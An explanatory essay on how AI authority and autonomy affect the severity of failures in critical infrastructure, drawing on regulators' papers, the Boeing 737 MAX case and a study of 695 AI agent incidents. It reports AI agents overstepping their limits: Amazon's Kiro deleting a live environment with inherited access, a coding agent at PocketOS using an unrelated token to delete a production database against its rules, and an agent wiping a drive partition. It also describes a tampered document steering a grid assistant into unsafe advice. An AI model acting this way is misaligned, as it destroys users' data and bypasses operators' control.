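# Does more control over critical infrastructure make AI failures worse?

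## What control, autonomy and severity mean in infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and networks that a society needs to function, such as power stations, electricity grids, waterworks and railways. Automatic controllers have run much of it for decades. Its owners now add artificial intelligence, mostly to predict when a machine will need repair, flag unusual sensor readings or advise control-room staff. In some plants, AI is more directly involved in running the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, including CISA, notes that some industrial controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as load balancing.

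Giving an AI more control over infrastructure tends to raise the worst harm a single failure could do. The harm to expect over a year also depends on how often the system goes wrong and how often a safeguard or a person catches the error in time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run computer networks, turns the common view that failures do more harm when an AI controls more into a design rule, "autonomy raises failure severity". It adds that the rule is qualitative and rests on no measurement.

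The most serious cases involve nuclear technology, where the term "nuclear response" is ambiguous. It can mean emergency response at a power plant, as in "Emergency Preparedness and Response" in the title of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety glossary (IAEA, 2022), or a military response with nuclear weapons. The question of AI control arises in both.

### The control loop

Engineers describe automatic control as a loop, and the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, names its parts. Suppose a plant needs the water in a tank to stay at two metres, called the set point. A sensor measures the level. A controller, usually a small computer, compares the reading with the set point and calculates how far to open the inlet valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that changes something physical. When the plant draws water and the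 level drops to 1.9 metres, the controller opens the valve a little further, then eases it back as the level recovers. Depending on the process, each pass through the loop takes from milliseconds to minutes.

The operator works outside this fast cycle, watching the level on a screen, and can change the set point or the controller's rule. Loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying another's set point. A program with no direct connection to the valve can then raise the water level by changing the set point from two metres to three.

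AI can enter at any of these places. It can filter the alarms that reach the operator, choose set points or take over the controller's job. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, describes a machine-learning agent from the chemical industry that held the level of a tank where a classic controller was not good enough, and worked perfectly after training. Bye, who works on nuclear control rooms at the Norwegian institute IFE, asks what a nuclear plant would require of such an agent. The first requirement is that the agent be confined to few inputs and few outputs, so that engineers can test it for exactly the job it has. The second is that something else in the plant limit the damage if the agent fails anyway.

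That something else is usually a safety system. The sensor, controller and valve belong to the control system, which keeps the plant at its intended settings. A safety system is separate equipment that shuts the process down or limits damage when control fails. On the tank it might be a switch at 3.5 metres with its own logic and shut-off valve. If the main sensor sticks at 1.5 metres, the controller will keep adding water as the level rises. When the water reaches the switch, the shut-off valve closes and the tank does not overflow.

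This works only while the two systems stay separate. If the safety system relied on the same stuck sensor, it would also read 1.5 metres and do nothing. According to NIST, designers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically separate from control systems, though some modern products let the two communicate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this separation a formal design criterion for American reactors. The reactor's protection system must remain reliable and independent after any single failure in the control system, even in a part that both systems share.

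### Authority and autonomy

"Control" covers two properties that vary separately, authority and autonomy. Authority is the set of physical or digital actions a system can take, and how large each can be. The tank controller's authority is limited to one valve and the flow that valve can pass. Autonomy is how much a system does between points of human involvement. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents with AI agents, uses a similar measure. Each combination of authority and autonomy has a plausible use in infrastructure.

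| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low authority | A program reads pump vibrations and proposes a repair date, which it enters in the schedule once an engineer agrees | A controller holds the level of one tank day and night, through a valve that cannot pass more than a set flow |
| High authority | After a blackout, a program proposes the switching steps that reconnect a region, and carries out each step once an operator approves it | A program balances load across a whole grid within milliseconds, faster than any person could react |

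The two uses in the bottom row come from *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), which sorts AI in infrastructure by the role it leaves for people. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The paper recommends this for restoring service after an outage. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it, which suits steady operation. With the human out of the loop, no person is routinely involved. The paper reserves this for routine operation and for jobs where people are physically too slow, provided the design itself guarantees safety. It also describes a "human in command", who sets the AI's goals and limits during a crisis.

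For Sharma and Pursiainen, the crucial difference is whether an operator is "in" or "on" the loop. An action needs approval from an operator in the loop, but it goes ahead unless an operator on the loop stops it. CISA and partner agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before the operators know about it.

Much of the writing on AI risk considers systems that gain authority and autonomy together, which makes it hard to tell which of them makes failures worse. The design rule for network agents, for example, uses a scale that starts with an assistant that can only read data and ends with a controller that carries out changes by itself. Each step up brings new powers as well as less supervision. The rule may well be right about the scale as a whole, but it cannot show that autonomy alone makes failures more severe.

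Severity, the size of the harm once a failure has taken effect, should also be kept separate from authority. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), plots AI systems on a chart with autonomy on one axis and the significance of a failure on the other. The regulators classify tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems as low in autonomy but high in significance. Such a tool operates no equipment, but if nobody spots its mistake, a reactor could run for years with defective protection. The regulators offer the chart as a way to think about risk and say it does not quantify risk.

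The same paper uses "autonomy" more narrowly than the table above does. For the three regulators, automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. For example, a reactor shuts down when a measurement passes its limit. Autonomy is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed for. Both kinds of system act without waiting for a person, but engineers can work out beforehand only what an automated system will do.

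### From information to full autonomy

The British safety consultancy Adelard gives a finer scale in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which it wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The scale has four levels, and at the lower two the AI takes no action itself.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Presents data and suggests nothing | Finding documents in answer to an operator's query |
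| Advice | Suggests an action, which an operator must actively accept | Pointing out a person on a security camera feed |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions of limited scope, which an operator can veto | Controlling the flow rate through a pipe |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, with little oversight | A vehicle that plans its own route from sensor data |

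At the lower two levels, an AI system can cause harm only through a person's decisions, which provides some protection but is far from a complete safeguard. A system that only presents information can leave out a critical fact, and Adelard expects operators to find omissions much harder to notice than false statements. Advice is even harder to check than information, because an operator can usually verify a fact elsewhere but has no comparable way to check the reasons behind a trained model's recommendation.

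Full autonomy is harder for safety engineers to analyse than limited control. A program that sets one flow rate can set it too high or too low, and an analyst may be able to list every way it can fail, even without knowing when it will. Adelard thinks a complete list is probably impossible for a program that plans its own sequences of actions across several systems. A monitor would then have no way to judge the plan beforehand and could react only once the plant had entered an unsafe state. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy to stay limited to uses that don't affect safety, or to settings with hard outer limits, such as a robot in an enclosed space. It advises researchers to develop assurance methods for the first three levels before attempting the fourth.

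The scale resembles an earlier one in NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027, which runs from no AI through "insight", "collaboration" and "operation" to "fully autonomous". Both scales follow autonomy more closely than authority. The program that reconnects a region after a blackout and the camera alarm would both count as "advice" on Adelard's scale, because an operator has to accept each suggestion. But wrongly accepting the camera's suggestion may send a guard to an empty corridor, while wrongly accepting a switching step may black out the region again. A system's level on the scale is therefore a poor guide to how bad its failures can be unless one also knows what the system operates.

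### Risk and expected harm

Nuclear engineers define risk by three questions, which Bye takes from the NRC: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? For the machine-learning agent on the tank, Bye answers the first two with confinement and testing and the third with back-up safety systems. The same questions give a simple formula for expected harm, the average harm per year:

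**Expected harm per year = Σ (f × q × S)**

The sum runs over the types of failure (what can go wrong). For each type, f is the number of times a year the system produces the wrong output, q is the probability that no technical or human safeguard stops that output before it takes effect, and S is the severity.

Some invented figures for the tank show how the terms interact. Twice a year the controller wrongly holds the inlet valve open. The safety system misses one in a hundred of these errors, and each miss causes an overflow that costs $500,000. The expected harm is 2 × 0.01 × $500,000, or $10,000 a year. The controller also lets the level drift twenty times a year. The operator misses half of these drifts, and each miss spoils $1,000 of product, so the expected harm is 20 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $10,000 a year. The two failures have the same expected harm, even though an overflow is five hundred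 times as severe as a missed drift.

Now suppose the plant fits a larger inlet valve, so that an overflow would do ten times the damage. The software is unchanged, but it has more authority, and the overflow term rises to $100,000 a year. If the plant also improves the safety system until it misses only one error in a thousand, the term falls back to $10,000 and total expected harm returns to its original level. But the worst single failure now costs $5 million, and reducing q does not lower that figure.

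Authority mainly affects S. It can also add terms to the sum, since a controller that gains a drain valve can empty the tank as well as flood it. Autonomy mainly affects q, because a system that does not wait for approval loses a chance to be corrected. The effect of losing that chance depends on how good the reviewer was. Autonomy can also raise f. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system which acts, examines the result and continues has more opportunities to turn one instruction into a chain of consequential actions. The paper also distinguishes how much freedom a system has from how reliably it uses that freedom, and f depends on both.

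Autonomy can also raise severity, though less directly, by letting an error run for hours before anyone looks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to advanced AI, goes further, claiming that autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". That is reasonable where damage builds up over time, but much less so where the first command does all the damage. In some jobs, autonomy lowers the expected harm. For example, a grid that needed human approval for every balancing action could collapse before the operator had read the request.

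An AI system with no authority over dangerous equipment can still add to the risk. The nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI that only studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to work more often than their designers intended.

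The formula is hard to apply to AI. Adelard warns that trained models have no full specification of correct behaviour, which undermines any claim to have found every hazard, so the sum may leave some out. The required reliability can also be very high. Bye remarks that 94 per cent correct answers may satisfy an AI engineer, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. An average is also a poor guide to a catastrophe that might happen once, so the worst case needs its own figure. Bye thinks a fully autonomous reactor might be acceptable on the moon, because acceptability depends largely on the worst case, which varies with the reactor's location.

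## What determines how much damage a wrong command can do

The damage from a wrong command comes from the process it sets in motion, so severity, the S in the formula for expected harm, depends on the plant as well as the software. Five factors are especially important: how much energy or hazardous material the process can release, how many devices or people one command reaches, how fast the process is compared with the time people need to intervene, whether anyone can undo the result, and how tightly the parts depend on each other. Extra authority increases some of these factors but not others.

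### Five factors behind severity

The energy in a system limits how much damage a wrong command can do. A wrong temperature setting in a kitchen oven spoils a meal, while the same mistake in a chemical plant can cause an explosion, because the plant holds far more heat, pressure and reactive material. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, class computers and household appliances as low-energy systems, transport and mining as medium, and nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants as high. Giving a program more authority doesn't change how much energy a plant holds, but it increases the share that one command can release, for instance when a program that could open one valve on a gas store is allowed to open them all. A command to stop may not remove the hazard at once. Nuclear fuel, for example, keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down.

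To estimate the most damage a wrong command can do, Williams and Yampolskiy imagine a hostile person who takes over the AI component and tries to do as much harm as possible. They treat the result as an upper limit because most AI failures are accidents and do much less harm. The estimate also depends on how far the analyst follows the effects. In a chemical plant, the AI's output is first an electrical signal, then a valve position, then a flow rate, and finally a change in a reaction downstream. An analyst who stops at the valve may miss the possibility of an explosion, so the paper recommends repeating the estimate at several points along the chain.

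A command's reach grows directly with the authority of the system that issues it. One smart thermostat that turns on a 2-kilowatt heater at the wrong moment makes no difference to an electricity grid. A central program that turns on a million of them adds 2 gigawatts of demand, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. An engineer who examined only one heater would not find the hazard. Reach also depends on how many people the equipment serves. A valve on a city's water main affects far more people than the same valve in a village, even if the software has identical permissions in both places.

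The damage from a wrong command depends partly on how quickly the harm unfolds compared with how quickly someone can respond. In automated stock trading, Williams and Yampolskiy note, a system can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before its operators realise that anything is wrong. Operators cannot stop even a slower failure in time if they cannot see what is happening, are not paying attention or have no means of correcting it. In *SoK*, their August 2026 review of frontier AI (large general-purpose models) in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues therefore propose timing the whole response, from the start of the unsafe behaviour until operators confirm that they have contained it. This measure includes delays after detection, such as an hour spent deciding to act on an alarm that sounded within a second.

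Greater authority can shorten the time operators have to respond. Suppose the water tank from the earlier example has a base of 10 square metres, a normal level of two metres and a rim at four metres, which leaves room for another 20 cubic metres. The inlet valve sticks open, nothing draws water, and the safety switch has failed. The operators have 20 minutes before the tank overflows if the valve passes 1 cubic metre a minute, but only five minutes if it passes 4.

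Whether a failure can be reversed depends more on which actions a system can take than on how many. An operator can close a valve that a program opened by mistake, but cannot recover the chlorine that has already escaped. A program with permission to start a thousand pumps may do little lasting harm if an operator can stop them all, while permission to vent one tank of toxic chemicals may be enough to cause a disaster. More authority therefore does not necessarily make failures less reversible, although a broad set of permissions is more likely to include a dangerous one. Authority over the means of recovery is especially risky, as when a software agent can delete both a database and its backups.

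Coupling is the extent to which a change in one part forces changes in others. A late delivery stops production at a factory that keeps an hour's supply of parts, but has no immediate effect at one that keeps a week's supply. Sharma and Pursiainen identify electricity and communications as the sectors where failures most often escalate, because so many other services depend on them. Authority can itself create coupling. When one program takes over two previously unrelated plants, a bad reading in the first can change what happens in the second.

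### Why harm can jump

Together, these factors do not make harm proportional to authority. Suppose the tank's operators always need ten minutes to notice the stuck valve and close it, and that the controller's authority is the maximum flow through the valve.

| Flow through the valve | Level after ten minutes | Water spilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cubic metre a minute | 3 metres | None |
| 1.9 cubic metres a minute | 3.9 metres | None |
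| 2.1 cubic metres a minute | 4 metres, the rim | 1 cubic metre |
| 4 cubic metres a minute | 4 metres, the rim | 20 cubic metres |

Raising the flow from 1 to 1.9 does no harm, but raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 causes a flood. If an electrical cabinet stands beside the tank, the first cubic metre of floodwater may do most of the damage and the next nineteen add little.

Back-up systems also make damage rise in steps, so the same wrong command can do very different amounts of harm depending on which back-ups work. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One analyst might put the worst result of its failure at a day's lost production, because a second cooling system would take over. If that system failed too, the plant could lose the reactor core, and if the containment building then failed as well, a meltdown could harm millions of people.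 Electricity grids have similar thresholds, which is partly why most blackouts stay small while a few, such as the North American one of 2003, affect tens of millions of people.

A record of harmless failures is therefore weak evidence about what will happen after the next increase in authority. An operator who gave the tank controller larger and larger valves and saw no spill at 1.5, 1.7 or 1.9 cubic metres a minute might conclude that authority has no effect on harm. The operator would learn much more by measuring how close the water came to the rim.

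### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers enlarged the authority of software on the 737 MAX that already acted without approval. Boeing had added this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, MCAS had responded to a false reading of the angle of attack.

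According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, the first design of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It worked only at higher speeds, when both the angle of attack and the G-force passed set limits. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. Degrees are an imperfect measure of authority, since the same movement has a stronger effect at higher speeds, but the committee considered the change significant, with "dramatic operational implications".

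The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains how the movements could add up. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, adding to whatever the pilots had not undone. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in the final six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected.

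The redesign also made it easier for a false reading to move the stabiliser. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, a high reading from that sensor was enough to trigger it, without any G-force condition. The redesign therefore gave a faulty sensor more opportunities to produce a wrong command (f) and allowed each wrong command to move the stabiliser further (S).

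Boeing had already built a more restricted MCAS for a military refuelling tanker, the KC-46. The House Transportation Committee describes the differences.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Once per activation, with limited power to lower the nose | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation, repeatedly |
| Sensors used | At least two | One |
| How pilots switch it off | By pulling back on the stick | By following the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

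In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and a "major" hazard did not require a second sensor. It kept that rating after the March 2016 enlargement, once pilots had tried the new version in a simulator. But the NTSB points out that the simulator only moved the stabiliser. It did not reproduce the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once, but the accident crews did not respond as it expected.

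The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international panel, found that Boeing also had not consistently updated the hazard assessment as the design changed. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that an official timeline faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the change. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed regulators many times. Both accounts may be partly right. According to Courthouse News, the same timeline found that staff of the US aviation regulator who took part in flight tests knew about the change, but the regulator's certification engineers said they did not.

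The crashes had other causes besides the larger movement. In November 2012, more than three years before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. On the flight just before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same sensor error, but the crew switched off the electric trim and flew on safely by hand. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched it off, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The regulator's later review, FAA (2022), lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the movement as separate safety issues. Two crashes are not enough evidence to tell whether the aircraft would have survived with a limit of 0.6 degrees.

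MCAS followed a fixed rule and was not AI, either, so the case provides no evidence on how often a trained model makes mistakes. Engineers could work out beforehand how it would respond to a bad sensor, and one of them asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure would make it vulnerable. The case still helps separate authority from autonomy. MCAS acted without a pilot's approval both before and after March 2016, but how much it could do, and in which conditions, changed.

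### Normal accidents

One bad sensor gave the crews a stall warning, conflicting instrument readings and an aircraft that kept lowering its nose. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents like these, in which faults combine in ways that operators cannot follow, result from two properties of the system.

Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators neither expect nor immediately see. Tight coupling means that parts have little slack between them, so a disturbance spreads before anyone has understood it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it has time to sort out problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its engineers can plan for most failures. According to Perrow, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident that no one could have understood as it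 happened. He calls such an accident "normal" because it results from the way the system works, even if it is very rare.

Adding equipment can make the problem worse. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. Williams and Yampolskiy draw a lesson for AI that explains its own faults, arguing that a system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason. They also describe a problem with early adaptive controllers, which adjust their model of a plant as they run. During a long quiet period, such a controller received too little information to keep its model accurate, and its estimates drifted until the plant suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation gave the controller the information it needed to correct itself, and the plant became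 stable again, leaving operators with no obvious sign of what had gone wrong.

Perrow's critics point to organisations that have run complex, hazardous systems for decades without a major accident. These critics, known as high reliability theorists, study what such organisations have in common, such as spare equipment, constant training in simulators and a culture of reporting small problems early. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable partly because central control tightens coupling while local control adds complexity, so an organisation cannot avoid both. The theorists answer that reliable organisations let people on the spot make decisions but hold everyone to the same goals and safety rules.

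Williams and Yampolskiy favour a reconciliation by Shrivastava and colleagues that is based on time. An accident may be inevitable in theory but take longer to happen than the plant will exist, in which case its inevitability has no practical importance. But a good safety record can also make people careless. Staff gradually find shortcuts around the written procedures, and these work well until an emergency requires the parts of the system to act closely together, which nobody is then ready for.

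The two sides disagree mostly about f, the frequency of errors, and q, the chance that safeguards miss them. A well-run organisation can keep both low for a long time. It has much less influence on S, because the energy in the plant and the number of people living nearby do not depend on how carefully the staff work. A good safety record also does not show that a system will stay safe after it is changed. Williams and Yampolskiy expect a larger role for AI to make systems harder to understand and normal accidents more common. This is plausible, but the theory includes no estimate of how much more common they would be.

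### Identical copies and cascades

AI can couple facilities that are not physically connected by pipes or cables. Many operators may run copies of the same model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten power stations each have an AI controller with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly shutting the station down on an unusually hot day. The grid can cope with the loss of two stations but not three. If the controllers fail independently, the chance of losing three or more on such a day is about 1 in 9,000. If all ten are copies that misread the heat in the same way, the chance is 1 in 100.

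The average loss is the same in both cases, one-tenth of a station per hot day, but a blackout is almost ninety times as likely, even though no controller has gained any authority. Real systems fall between the two cases, because copies receive different sensor data and models from different suppliers may share some of their training data. Copies are especially dangerous as back-ups for each other, because an error in the main controller will probably appear in the spare as well. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once.

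Shared models are one of four ways AI can amplify a cascade, according to Thapa and colleagues. Another is by creating new links between systems. For example, a manipulated forecast of electricity demand can change which power stations run, and protective equipment then reacts to the result. AI can also spread a failure before people have time to investigate. The review contrasts this with physical failures that spread over hours, but this overstates the difference for electricity grids, where equipment can trip within seconds without any AI.

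The fourth way involves AI meant to protect the system. For example, one controller on a grid might cut power to correct an overload, a controller on a neighbouring part might interpret the drop as a fault and add power, and the first might then cut again. If each correction is larger than the last, the two safeguards turn a small disturbance into a large one, even though both may be working as designed. Thapa and colleagues think such loops can arise by themselves or because an attacker has found inputs that trigger them.

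The evidence for all four is thin. Of the 226 sources in the review, only 23 deal with how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on cascades sparse and say that their counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often incidents occur. Their subject is security, so they include accidental failures only where these overlap with concerns such as misuse, attack or loss of control. They therefore identify conditions under which AI could amplify a cascade, but do not estimate how likely that is.

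Its main example is a hypothetical AI assistant that advises the operators of an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching step. An operator who is short of time accepts it. The step strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other software reuses the same false information and delays the recovery. Limiting the assistant's authority over equipment would not prevent this cascade, because the assistant has none and the operator carries out the switching.

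## What recorded failures of AI agents show about autonomy

Most publicly recorded failures of AI agents come from ordinary software, where agents write code, manage files and buy things for their users. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, sorts 695 such incidents by the agent's autonomy. It describes how failures change as agents do more by themselves, but it does not score their severity, so it cannot show whether they also get worse.

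### How the study sorted 695 incidents

Two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, collect reports of deployed AI systems that caused harm or controversy. Together they held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. The researchers searched them for 98 agent products by name, for the databases' own "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates, which the researchers checked against the original news reports. They excluded 255 because the system was not a deployed agent, it had caused no actual failure, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

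A random sample of 280 of the other 2,775 records, screened to find what the search had missed, contained 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all that qualified. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

The researchers coded autonomy by what people were doing when the failure happened. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each of the system's steps. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent led, and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. The high-autonomy group therefore includes both agents whose plan a person approved in advance and agents whose users saw only a summary afterwards. Only the users who approved a plan had a chance to prevent the failure.

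Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents to test their consistency. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two coders agree on everything. Kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the twelve types of failure, several of which can apply to one incident. The coders applied the categories in much the same way, but their coding still depended on the accuracy of the news reports.

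| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |
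| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or return control to a person does not work | 25 | 17 |
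| No effective repair | Nobody can undo the action or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for emotional support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

All twelve failure types occur at both levels of autonomy. This is not very surprising, because the researchers derived the types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. They describe the result as a property of their classification, not a finding about agents in general.

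At low autonomy, "no effective repair" usually meant that a false statement could not be corrected, such as a chatbot's claim that a journalist had committed the crimes he reported on. At high autonomy, it usually meant that an action could not be undone. Google's Antigravity agent, which was supposed to clear the temporary files of one project, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system and could not put the person back. The severity of a failure depends partly on whom it affects and whether it can be undone, but the study does not count how many incidents harmed outsiders or were permanent. Its examples show that such failures happen at high autonomy, but not how much more common they are than at low autonomy.

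The largest difference is in "no timely intervention", which was recorded in 6 low-autonomy incidents and 54 high-autonomy ones, or about 1 and 22 per cent of each group. The researchers warn against inferring rates from these counts, because the databases reflect what people chose to report. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and most high-autonomy cases are from the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. Part of the difference also follows from the definitions, because an agent counts as highly autonomous if it acts between points of human involvement, when people are likely to find out about a failure too late.

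The high-autonomy failures were not consistently more severe than the low-autonomy ones. The low-autonomy group includes the death of a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment, who was travelling to meet a chatbot persona that had told him it was real. The high-autonomy group includes a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot and a case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and ended up paying about $31 for a dozen.

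### Amazon's Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in part of mainland China for about 13 hours. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an engineer had assigned Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that this time it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

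Four people told the Financial Times that the agent then chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on and that the service was down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report.

Amazon instead attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools, a claim Amazon calls entirely false. After the December event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

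The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both blame excessive access. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but this does not explain why the environment was deleted, and Amazon's statement does not mention the deletion. In terms of expected harm, the permissions determined how much Kiro could destroy (S), the missing second approval removed a chance to stop it (q), and the choice to delete was the error itself (f). The harm seems to have been small despite the long outage, because customers' own systems can run for half a day without a tool for tracking costs.

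### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how PocketOS lost its database on 24 April 2026.

A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. When it came across a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. This required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system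 carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost its live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

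Railway later recovered all of the data, Abdelwahab reports for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which to choose. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has since extended this to deletions made through commands sent by software.

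A person who ran the same command with the same token would have deleted the same database. The agent's autonomy mattered because nobody saw the command before it ran, but the token and the location of the backups determined how much the command destroyed. The loss looked permanent but turned out to be temporary because there were backups at another site.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for everything one mistake can reach before the agent needs new authorisation. The blast radius depends on the agent's credentials, network connections and tools, including other services that can act on its behalf. A warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce it. At PocketOS, the agent's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not asked for, but the token still allowed them.

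The obvious remedy is to give each agent only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend it as a defence against losing control of AI systems. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a year of deployments inside one organisation in which overly narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. The paper's solution is to let an agent examine all the evidence and propose a change, while a separate account with narrower permissions carries out the approved operation.

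Restricting agents' write access would not prevent every serious failure. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several major outages within a week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but no longer mentioned them by the time of the meeting it was prepared for. Amazon says only one of the outages involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It is unclear whether this was the six-hour outage. If it was, an AI that only gave advice contributed to far more disruption than Kiro did by deleting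 an environment.

### Autonomy as a design rule

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* states as a design rule, without measurements, that more autonomy makes failures more severe. The Kiro and PocketOS incidents fit this rule. But each step up the rule's autonomy scale gives an agent more permissions as well as less supervision, and in both incidents the permissions determined how much the agent could destroy.

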